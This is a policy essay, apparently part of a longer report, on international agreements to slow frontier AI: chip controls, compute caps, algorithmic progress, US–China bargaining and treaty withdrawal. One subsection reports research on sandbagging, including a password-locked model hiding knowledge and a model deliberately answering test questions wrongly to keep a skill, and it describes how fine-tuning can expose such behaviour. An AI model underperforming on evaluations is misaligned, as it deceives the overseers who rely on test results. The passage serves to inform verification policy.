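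Few governments could ignore this pressure, but it would hurt countries with no plans to build frontier AI and give large outsiders a reason to finance their own chip industries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder condition. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Some governments might find this easier to accept than a pact run by two rival powers, but the agency would have to be strict enough to withhold chips from a friendly country with weak rules.

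Plan A puts more emphasis on benefits. According to 80,000 Hours, it would allow companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability. This gives a country a good reason to join, since it could soon have advanced AI. However, a country that stayed out could still read the research that companies publish under the plan. Plan A therefore depends more on controlling chips than the MIRI draft does, since the draft also restricts research.

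The benefits could be unpopular with the people meant to receive them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt's objection that Canadian voters would not let China build thousands of data centres there, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily destroy them. Mowshowitz does not consider this an especially hard part of the plan, as long as it makes economic sense. More host countries would also mean more sites to inspect.

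The MIRI draft reserves sanctions for countries that the benefits of joining fail to attract. The nuclear record suggests that sanctions would not stop every country. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and expanded its arsenal under sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be about as dangerous as a nuclear war, so an AI agreement would have to prevent every such exception. Sanctions would also be hard to use against a supplier. The European Union, for instance, could retaliate by restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

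Letting the suppliers join early would reduce this risk, because they would not yet have a finished deal to hold up, but it would also slow negotiations and make leaks more likely. Scher and colleagues keep their council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but would let it invite other countries to its discussions without a vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A on LessWrong, doubts that China would accept being outvoted by democracies, or that either power would give third countries a tie-breaking vote.

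Plan A cannot control new chips without the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. *Introducing Plan A* calls bringing in other countries a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, which may be true of most countries but not of these three. The two powers could bargain with the chip suppliers first and offer them a vote limited to chip production and exports. Other countries could join later on terms published in advance.

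### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls can stop an outsider from training a large model, but running one that somebody else has published takes much less hardware. The outsider can also train a published model further, which takes far less computing power than training a new one from scratch.

Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, which are not far behind the best closed ones. The LessWrong critique puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, so if the best open-weight model is Chinese, it is probably at least that far behind the best closed model. During a pause, developers that kept advancing and publishing at their old pace would close this gap and reach the ceiling within the first year. Any outsider with enough chips could then build on their models.

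Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more compute than their draft agreement would allow, and the developers of many had published the parameters. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but prohibits training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach that limit in about six months at 40 percent of full speed, so a group willing to train for longer could break the rule without a larger cluster.

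Plan A's ban on new advanced open-weight models would stop later releases from adding to the problem, but it could deter the countries the deal needs. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that open models appeal to governments worried about their sovereignty because they offer more control than a contract with an American provider. The ban would also require Washington to reverse its 2025 policy of promoting American open models.

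Critics also object that a ban would concentrate power, because people could use advanced AI only on computers that governments monitor. The LessWrong critique is mainly about surveillance. With an open-weight model, even a mid-sized company can keep its data on servers it controls. Plan A would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data, and up to 100 billion without any such guarantee. The critic compares open models to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it and using it does not look suspicious.

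Someone on the Plan A team, apparently Kokotajlo, replied that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and would still be better than the alternatives proposed so far. The reply argued that Plan A limits concentration of power in other ways, by spreading frontier AI among more companies and countries and by showing the public how developers train it. When another commenter warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, a further reply conceded that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that defences built in the scenario's early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

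Those defences do not exist yet, so dropping the ban entirely would be very risky. A narrower rule could allow developers to publish models well below the ceiling, once testers had checked how much the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Users who wanted privacy could still use open models, but would have to accept weaker ones. The rule would also have to bind developers in third countries, since a single model published above the permitted level would be available everywhere.

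## Limits that technical progress outruns

Countries could comply with every term of a slowdown agreement and still end up with the AI they meant to delay. A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model, but developers keep learning to get more from each operation, and they can also improve a model after training. Negotiators can add other limits, but each leaves a gap, and the broadest are hard to verify.

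### How quickly a compute cap loses force

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, a fixed cap will allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years as when it was set. With a yearly factor of 6, it would allow 216 times as much over the same period. In general, a yearly factor of g gives a gain of gᵗ after t years.

Estimates of g vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that

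C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Meta's three model families give very different values of k, so the range runs from 1 to 50.

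MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures, from 16× to 60× per year, for 2023 to 2025. The analysis tracks how fast the least compute anyone had used to reach a given capability fell. It includes gains from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Its author expected that minimum to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

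The figure of 6 is the better guide to how far the best model at the cap would advance, while the catch-up figure better indicates how soon someone with few chips could match an existing model. The MIRI draft's ban starts at a hundred times the compute that requires approval, so after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a developer could train a model without approval that was as capable as one the draft prohibited at signing.

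| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (the 2024 paper) | 27× | 4.2 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 216× | 2.6 years |
| 20× (MIRI, expected) | 8,000× | 1.5 years |
| 60× (MIRI, highest) | 216,000× | 1.1 years |

A cap would still slow progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute were held fixed, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with a recent pace of 0.55. At 0.3 units a year, an advance as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about two years.

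### Whether the gains would continue

All these rates come from years in which developers had more and more compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what happens when that growth slows. In their model, algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth of experimental compute also halves the growth of efficiency. If E stops growing, A still improves, but by a smaller proportion each year. With β set at 1 for illustration, a rate that starts at 3× a year produces a gain of 4.3 times over three years instead of 27. A rate that starts at 6× produces 6.4 times instead of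 216.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect slower gains. The 2024 paper estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small language models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a figure of about 77 times, but this is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. A cap might therefore keep developers below the scale at which the next big idea yields large gains.

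A cap on each training run does not limit the number of runs. According to the LessWrong post *plan a by ai 2040*, Plan A would let compute production grow fourfold a year, and the American ceiling in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. Developers could use their growing stock of chips to run ever more experiments just below the cap. An agreement would also have to limit experimental compute to get the slower decay in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

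The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of hardware. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits would not prevent very fast progress, and safeguards that were adequate at first could soon fall short.

### What a training cap does not count

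Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem in many steps. A cap on training compute doesn't count the operations a model uses to answer. The MIRI draft's controls on training methods also don't cover techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting.

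Better data, like a better algorithm, lets a model learn more from the same number of operations. A developer can get such data from a stronger model through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The operations that went into the existing model don't appear in the new model's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because this hidden compute would have distorted it. Under a cap, developers could still distill from any of the dozens of models that had exceeded it before signing.

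The use of AI systems to do AI research on hardware meant for customers is the hardest gap to close. An AI system that designs experiments or writes training code is running inference, just as it does when it serves a customer. Power meters and slow cables between chips can help separate inference from training, but they can't show what the inference is for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer this way. That judgement becomes less reliable with each new generation of models.

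### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it catches | What escapes it | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Any project that needs a lot of hardware | Better algorithms; moving chips from customers to research | Fairly easy at declared sites |
| Training compute | Large training runs | Better algorithms and data, distillation, longer computation in use | Moderate, if inspectors can tell training from inference |
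| Share of compute spent on research | Experiments, including those that AI systems run | Research disguised as customer work; ideas that need few experiments | Hard, because inspectors must know the purpose of the work |
| Capability tests | Dangerous skills, whatever their source | Skills that testers miss, or that a model gains after the test | Hard; testers need close access to the model |
| Restrictions on research topics | New methods, before anyone uses them | Work under another name; theory that needs no data centre | Very hard; mostly interviews, code reviews and whistleblowers |
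| Safety cases | Dangers that no specific rule mentions | Errors in the argument; systems that change after approval | Hard, because experts must judge the argument |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, so inspectors don't need a rule for every danger. But the two governments' experts could disagree about the same evidence, whereas a count of chips leaves less to interpret.

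Negotiators would have to cap the amount of compute a company uses for research, as well as the share. If the only limit were 10 percent of its compute, a company whose chip stock quadruples each year could quadruple its research compute each year too.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than the operations used to train it, because capabilities make a model dangerous. They chose to limit operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability test can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but only after the model exists and could be stolen. Combining the limits helps, since a compute cap can keep most developers well below the danger level while models are tested for unexpected capabilities.

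### Models that behave differently when tested

Companies normally want high test scores, but under a capability ceiling, a low score lets them keep a stronger model. Volkswagen faced a similar incentive with its diesel cars. Its software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

An AI developer could do much the same. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and others trained a model to hide dangerous knowledge unless the user typed a password. A model may also underperform on a test without its developer intending it. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately answered arithmetic questions wrongly after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

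If a model hides its abilities, testers can sometimes reveal them by briefly training it on correct answers before the test. Ryan Greenblatt and others found in 2024 that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a skill that a model had been trained to show only when given a password. Treaty inspectors would need permission to modify the model, which is more intrusive than asking it questions. They would also need correct answers to train it on, which may be hard to get once a model exceeds human experts.

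### Tightening the limits over time

An agreement could lower its compute cap on a schedule. But if the cap fell threefold a year while algorithms improved sixfold, effective compute would still double every year and reach eight times its starting level after three. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. To offset even threefold annual progress, the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years, so inspectors would need to watch single chips. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

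A schedule also needs a way to respond if progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could give a warning. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the runs where the pace had not changed. In the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the alarm's threshold of 2. An alarm like this is reliable enough to trigger a review, but not to cut the cap automatically. During a pause, inspectors would also have fewer new models to measure.

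The MIRI draft makes a technical body responsible for revising the limits. Companies must send it the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, so it would see some algorithmic progress as it happened. Its director could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days, after which either the United States or China could veto it. The director could therefore act fast enough in an emergency, but a government whose companies had most to gain from the old limit could use its veto to restore it a month later.

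### Restricting research

Because the limits can't keep tightening indefinitely, Scher and colleagues would also slow the progress that makes tightening necessary. Their draft covers general training methods that greatly raise capability or save compute, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Their precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise.

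They also worry about sudden advances. The 2024 paper credits the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to about two years of progress. Another such idea could undermine the agreement with little warning. A new kind of AI that needed far fewer chips would be worse, because the inspection system depends on chips being scarce.

The first objection to these restrictions is that it is hard to decide which techniques they should cover. A technique that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model cheaply may also help someone train a general one. Alignment researchers often need to study the same training methods, so a broad ban could obstruct the work the slowdown is meant to make time for. Enforcement would also be uneven, and a government that respected the ban would lose ground to one that quietly let its researchers continue.

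American law is another obstacle. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the courts never settled whether the government can forbid citizens to publish such secrets they work out themselves, and AI research is far more widespread than bomb design was.

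Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest a less intrusive course. If most gains depend on scale, a limit on large experiments would hold back much progress without policing ideas, and inspectors already know how to look for large experiments. Negotiators could then limit research bans to a few methods that directly defeat inspection, such as training across many small hidden sites. The agreement would still be exposed to an efficient new idea that worked on a small cluster, so the choice depends on how likely negotiators think such an idea is.

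### A discovery that no rule covers

*AI 2040*, the Plan A scenario, describes progress that its rules don't anticipate. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. The economic value would be huge. But safety cases in the scenario depend on studying a model before companies deploy it, and a model that picks up new skills afterwards would invalidate them. The method would also greatly help any covert project. Counting chips would not reveal the problem, and testing a model's capabilities on the day of release could miss it.

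In the scenario, other countries learn of the work immediately because companies have to publish their research. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two leaders eventually agree to one. The rules don't specify what should happen after a discovery is published.

The MIRI draft would instead limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so those runs could not use a newly discovered method until the technical body added it. This would delay the use of beneficial techniques. The restriction also would not apply to smaller runs. Because a system that learns on the job makes many small updates to its parameters, the drafters would need to specify whether those updates together count as one training run.

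Plan A accepts the gap in its rules because it relies on publication to expose new dangers. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, when METR assessed the risks at AI companies, it had to decide in advance which questions to ask and had no room for open-ended ones, such as how a company trains its models. The blog argues that if outsiders could see all the research and repeat the experiments, they could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Regulators could also use broader rules, because competitors would notice if a company broke the spirit of a rule.

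If companies had to publish new methods, they would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Covert projects and outsiders would benefit too. As a compromise, companies could show new methods to inspectors from both countries first and publish them after a short review. Fewer people would be looking for dangers during the review, but the parties could restrict a technique like continual learning before it became public.

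## Terms that freeze one side's lead

China would catch up if American companies had to publish their methods, as Plan A proposes, but would stay behind if a deal held each country's chips at their present level. Any limit therefore affects how strong each country will be ten years later, and either government could refuse to sign for that reason. China may fear that a deal would make its inferiority permanent, while the United States may fear giving away an advantage it has paid for. Even terms that suit both governments at signing can stop suiting one of them when the balance of power shifts.

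### Who is ahead, and in what

American companies have the best models, but not by much. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a newer Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This comparison doesn't sort models by country, but Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so China's lag may have shrunk.

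Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. It is now 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Chinese models could still be several months behind, because a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability when models approach the maximum score on a test. Stanford HAI warns that AI is advancing faster than the tests used to measure it.

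The gap in compute is much wider, about seven to one by Epoch AI's estimates. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out state funding.

China's strengths are in electricity and manufacturing. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, and the LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* says it also leads in power plants, transformers, batteries and rare earths. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that if Beijing came to see AI as a matter of the Communist Party's survival, it could push towards a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Filling it with chips would be harder, because at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a 10-gigawatt site would hold about 7 million H100s, more than three times China's estimated total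 at the end of 2025.

The choice of what to limit therefore matters as much as how strict the limits are. A ceiling on capability would erase a US lead of a few months, whereas a freeze on chips would preserve a US lead of seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes American debate for concentrating on chips, frontier models and cloud services, a focus that makes the US position look stronger than it is and obscures the markets where China could do well. A deal that covered only chips and models would leave China free to extend its advantage in robots and power supply.

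### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. One of his answers, the commitment problem, applies to an AI race too. A race harms both sides, so some division of the gains would suit both better than racing. But no court can hold them to that division, and a side that grows stronger will demand more. If the side losing ground foresees a large enough shift, nothing its rival can offer today will make up for those later demands, and the weakening side does better by racing at once.

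Suppose AI will bring benefits worth 100 in each of two decades, a race reduces each side's total by 10, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a race today, but would have only a 50 percent chance after a ten-year slowdown in which the follower catches up. Racing today is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to the leader and 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to the follower. A lasting 90–10 split of the benefits would give them 180 and 20, so both should prefer it to racing today.

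By the second decade, however, the follower could get 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 by racing, so it would no longer accept 10. The leader could then keep at most 60. Even if the leader had taken all 100 in the first decade, its total would be 160, less than the 170 it could have had by racing at the start, so the deal fails even though neither side has cheated. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 80 percent, the follower would get 10 by racing in the second decade, no more than its share of the original split, and the deal could last.

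Better inspection doesn't solve this. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues against Plan A that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule, but gives it no reason to keep accepting the rule as relative power changes. The AI case is easier in one respect than the wars Fearon had in mind. Power often shifts because one country's economy outgrows another's, which no treaty controls, but the terms of an AI slowdown would themselves cause much of the shift, so negotiators can choose how fast the gap closes. A rule that made companies publish their research, for instance, would shorten the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model.

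### Would China want a deal?

Plan A expects China to want a slowdown because China is behind. In its scenario, the United States enters 2029 with better models and far more compute, which would widen its lead, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI gets more powerful.

The LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* gives reasons to doubt that Beijing would see things this way. It isn't clear that the American lead will grow, that a lead of about eight months would bring general dominance, or that Chinese leaders would recognise the danger in time if it did. China, a rising and confident country, would have to decide within a few years that only an extraordinarily invasive agreement could save it. Friedman goes further, arguing that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still refuse an agreement. They treat technological self-reliance as part of the regime's security, and might prefer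 weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that comes with foreign inspectors.

China may also have planned to be behind for a while. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag in compute and models for about ten years while it builds up its own chip industry and tries to win on applications, where its factories help. Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) notes that Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, whereas the Trump administration speaks of a race that somebody wins. A government that doesn't expect a final winner can accept being behind for a time. Much of this dispute is therefore about when superintelligence will arrive, because the ten-year strategy would fail if it came around 2030, as it does in the AI Futures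 Project's no-deal scenario.

In its reply to the critique, apparently written by Kokotajlo, the Plan A team concedes that the argument weakens if China catches up or never realises that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But it adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind generally has more to gain from one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and probably don't take loss of control very seriously. He doesn't expect them to sign as long as they hold both views.

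His reply gives one side a motive, but both sides must agree to a deal. The further behind China is, the less Washington needs an agreement, and Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The best time to negotiate may be when neither government is confident of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states pause more readily, which supports this view, although there is also less time to detect a breakout when the follower is close behind.

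### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have not publicly accepted or rejected a joint slowdown. So far they have objected to proposals that would also keep China behind. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development while continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

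Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to Amodei's framing and had taken no position on any particular way of pacing development. He expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their competitive consequences as well as their safety benefits. Beijing does seem to see such benefits. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names the danger of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view that Chinese leaders take loss of control lightly, though official guidance can name a danger that leaders would not give up much to avoid.

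Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, supports the US proposal for an AI incident alert system. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he says the two countries would only need to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not build strategic trust first. That reasoning is harder to apply to a slowdown, because an alert system leaves each country as strong as it was, while a slowdown could make it harder for China to catch up. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could have this effect.

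### Quarrels that could break the bargain

American export controls could freeze the US lead if they stayed in place during a slowdown, because China would be bound by both the controls and the slowdown, and the United States only by the slowdown. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the controls restrict chips but are really aimed at advanced AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to frontier compute. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly by encouraging smuggling. He would either enforce them properly or repeal them.

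Distillation is a newer grievance. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States was seeking a monopoly.

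Under a slowdown, the quarrel over distillation could become a dispute about compliance. If a Chinese company approached the ceiling by distilling an American model, Washington might call that theft and a breach of the agreement, while Beijing called it normal practice. Negotiators would have to specify in the text how distillation counts towards the limits. The quarrel did not prevent talks in September, when Bessent announced the AI dialogue twelve days after the accusation, but neither government had to give anything up to hold one.

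A crisis over Taiwan, where most of the most advanced processors are made, could do more damage. Brundage and Werner warn that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might accelerate plans to invade the island or target the most vulnerable points in the chip supply. Terms that locked in a seven-to-one American lead could encourage that fear. A smaller crisis might be enough to interrupt a deal. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. If it suspended AI inspections in the same way, the United States could no longer inspect Chinese data centres just when it trusted China least.

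### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known attempt to lock in unequal military strength by agreement began in November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries together scrap dozens of ships, including many still under construction.

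Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of American strength, which they considered the minimum for defending their home waters. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the parties stopped building such ships for ten years.

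In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which would make it hard for either to use its larger fleet near Japan. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also knew that the United States could build far more ships than Japan in an open race, so a ratio of 60 percent was better than Japan could expect without a treaty.

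The treaty ended the battleship race and saved all the parties a lot of money. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the parties competed in building those until the London treaty of 1930. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, which they saw as a national humiliation. The London treaty allowed Japan about 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which made these officers angrier. In 1934 Japan demanded parity, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December, and the limits lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

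The treaty fits Fearon's account only partly. Japan's economy was still much smaller than America's in 1934, and the bigger change was in who held power in Tokyo and what they wanted. The limits lasted almost fifteen years from signing, which is longer than Plan A requires (2029 to 2040). But the present ratio in chips is much more lopsided. A freeze at today's shares would set it at 5 to 0.7, compared with the treaty's 5 to 3. Battleships also took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a country that fell behind had time to respond.

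### Terms that both sides could accept

| Remedy | What China would gain | What the United States would give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings on capability | Parity in the best models | A lead of several months | Unequal compute remains |
| Staged convergence | A growing share of compute | Part of its compute lead, gradually | Either side may leave before the last steps |
| Chips in exchange for inspection | Legal access to better chips | Some control over exports | China depends on a rival's chips |
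| Separation from other disputes | Inspections that survive a crisis | A source of leverage | Chip sales are hard to separate |

Plan A combines equal ceilings with unequal compute. Kokotajlo says that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, a serious concession, but keep its lead in compute, and that negotiators could adjust either one. Japan made a similar bargain in 1922, when it accepted fewer ships in exchange for fewer American bases nearby. Friedman objects that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the most likely to fail in Washington, and that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. He may be right about the extremes, but the American lead in models is already short, so giving it up would be a smaller concession than in 2023.

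Staged convergence would change each side's share of permitted chips on a published schedule. To narrow the American lead from 7:1 to 3:1 in eight years, China's permitted stock would have to grow about 11 percent faster each year than the American one. Small steps ease the commitment problem because neither side faces a sudden loss that would justify racing first. The agreement could make each step depend on a clean inspection record. China would compare the schedule with what it could achieve alone. If Huawei's output falls to 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, as Epoch AI thinks possible, even a slow schedule would look generous for some years. It would look less generous if China's chip industry caught up within a decade.

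The United States could trade chips for inspection by licensing sales only to Chinese data centres that registered their chips and admitted inspectors. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the modest measures he supports. Chinese companies would have less reason to buy from smugglers, and each sale would improve the inventory. Beijing might still hesitate to rely on the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but a remote shut-off of the kind Plan A proposes would confirm the regulators' suspicion. American officials would worry that the chips would stay in China if the deal collapsed.

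Arms control has sometimes survived disputes over other issues. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, yet less than three weeks later Soviet leaders received Richard Nixon in Moscow and signed the first agreement limiting strategic missiles. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any chance of the US Senate approving the next agreement, though both sides largely kept to its limits for several years. An AI agreement could state that inspections continue despite sanctions, tariffs or a crisis over Taiwan. But it could not treat chip exports as separate, because each sale would change the balance of compute that the agreement was meant to settle.

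## Political reversal and withdrawal

Instead of cheating, a government that turns against a slowdown can give notice and leave, or stay and stop doing what it promised. Plan A's deal would have to last from 2029 to 2040, through the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. The party in the White House changed at 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024. At that rate, there is about an 82 percent chance that at least one of those two elections would bring in the other party. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of collapse or serious damage in the deal's first decade at 48 percent, equivalent to a risk of about 6 percent a year.

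### How support wears away

The losses from a slowdown come early, and the people who bear them notice. A company has to shelve the model it planned to sell, and investors who paid for fast growth see their shares fall. Both have a lot to lose and enough money to lobby. Everyone shares the benefits, but the main one is avoiding a disaster, which is harder to notice than a loss.

A successful deal may not win over its critics. People who think the limits prevented a disaster and people who think there was never any danger both expect years without a disaster, so such years give neither group a reason to change its mind. Meanwhile, the burdens of the deal keep adding up. If an alarming incident persuaded the public to accept the deal, memories of it will fade, and a slowdown that works should lead to few new incidents.

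Domestic politics could end the deal even if neither country runs a covert project. For example, the two countries might sign in 2029. By 2031 AI companies are running advertisements about medical treatments that the limits have delayed, and Congress cuts the inspectors' budget. Inspections of American sites fall behind schedule. China complains that it is opening its own sites for nothing in return, and it admits fewer American inspectors. In 2032 a presidential candidate promises to end the deal and wins. The new president then gives notice of withdrawal, citing Chinese obstruction.

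### How often states leave

Withdrawal is uncommon, but not as rare as lawyers once assumed. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had ever lost a member through withdrawal. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, and 14 percent of those from the first five years after the war had. Some of these exits were routine, as when a state left an old treaty on joining its replacement. Another tally lists 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or 0.8 percent.

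These rates probably understate the danger to an AI deal. Helfer's figures exclude bilateral treaties, which states leave much more often and which end when one party withdraws. Many treaties also require so little of their members that nobody gains by leaving.

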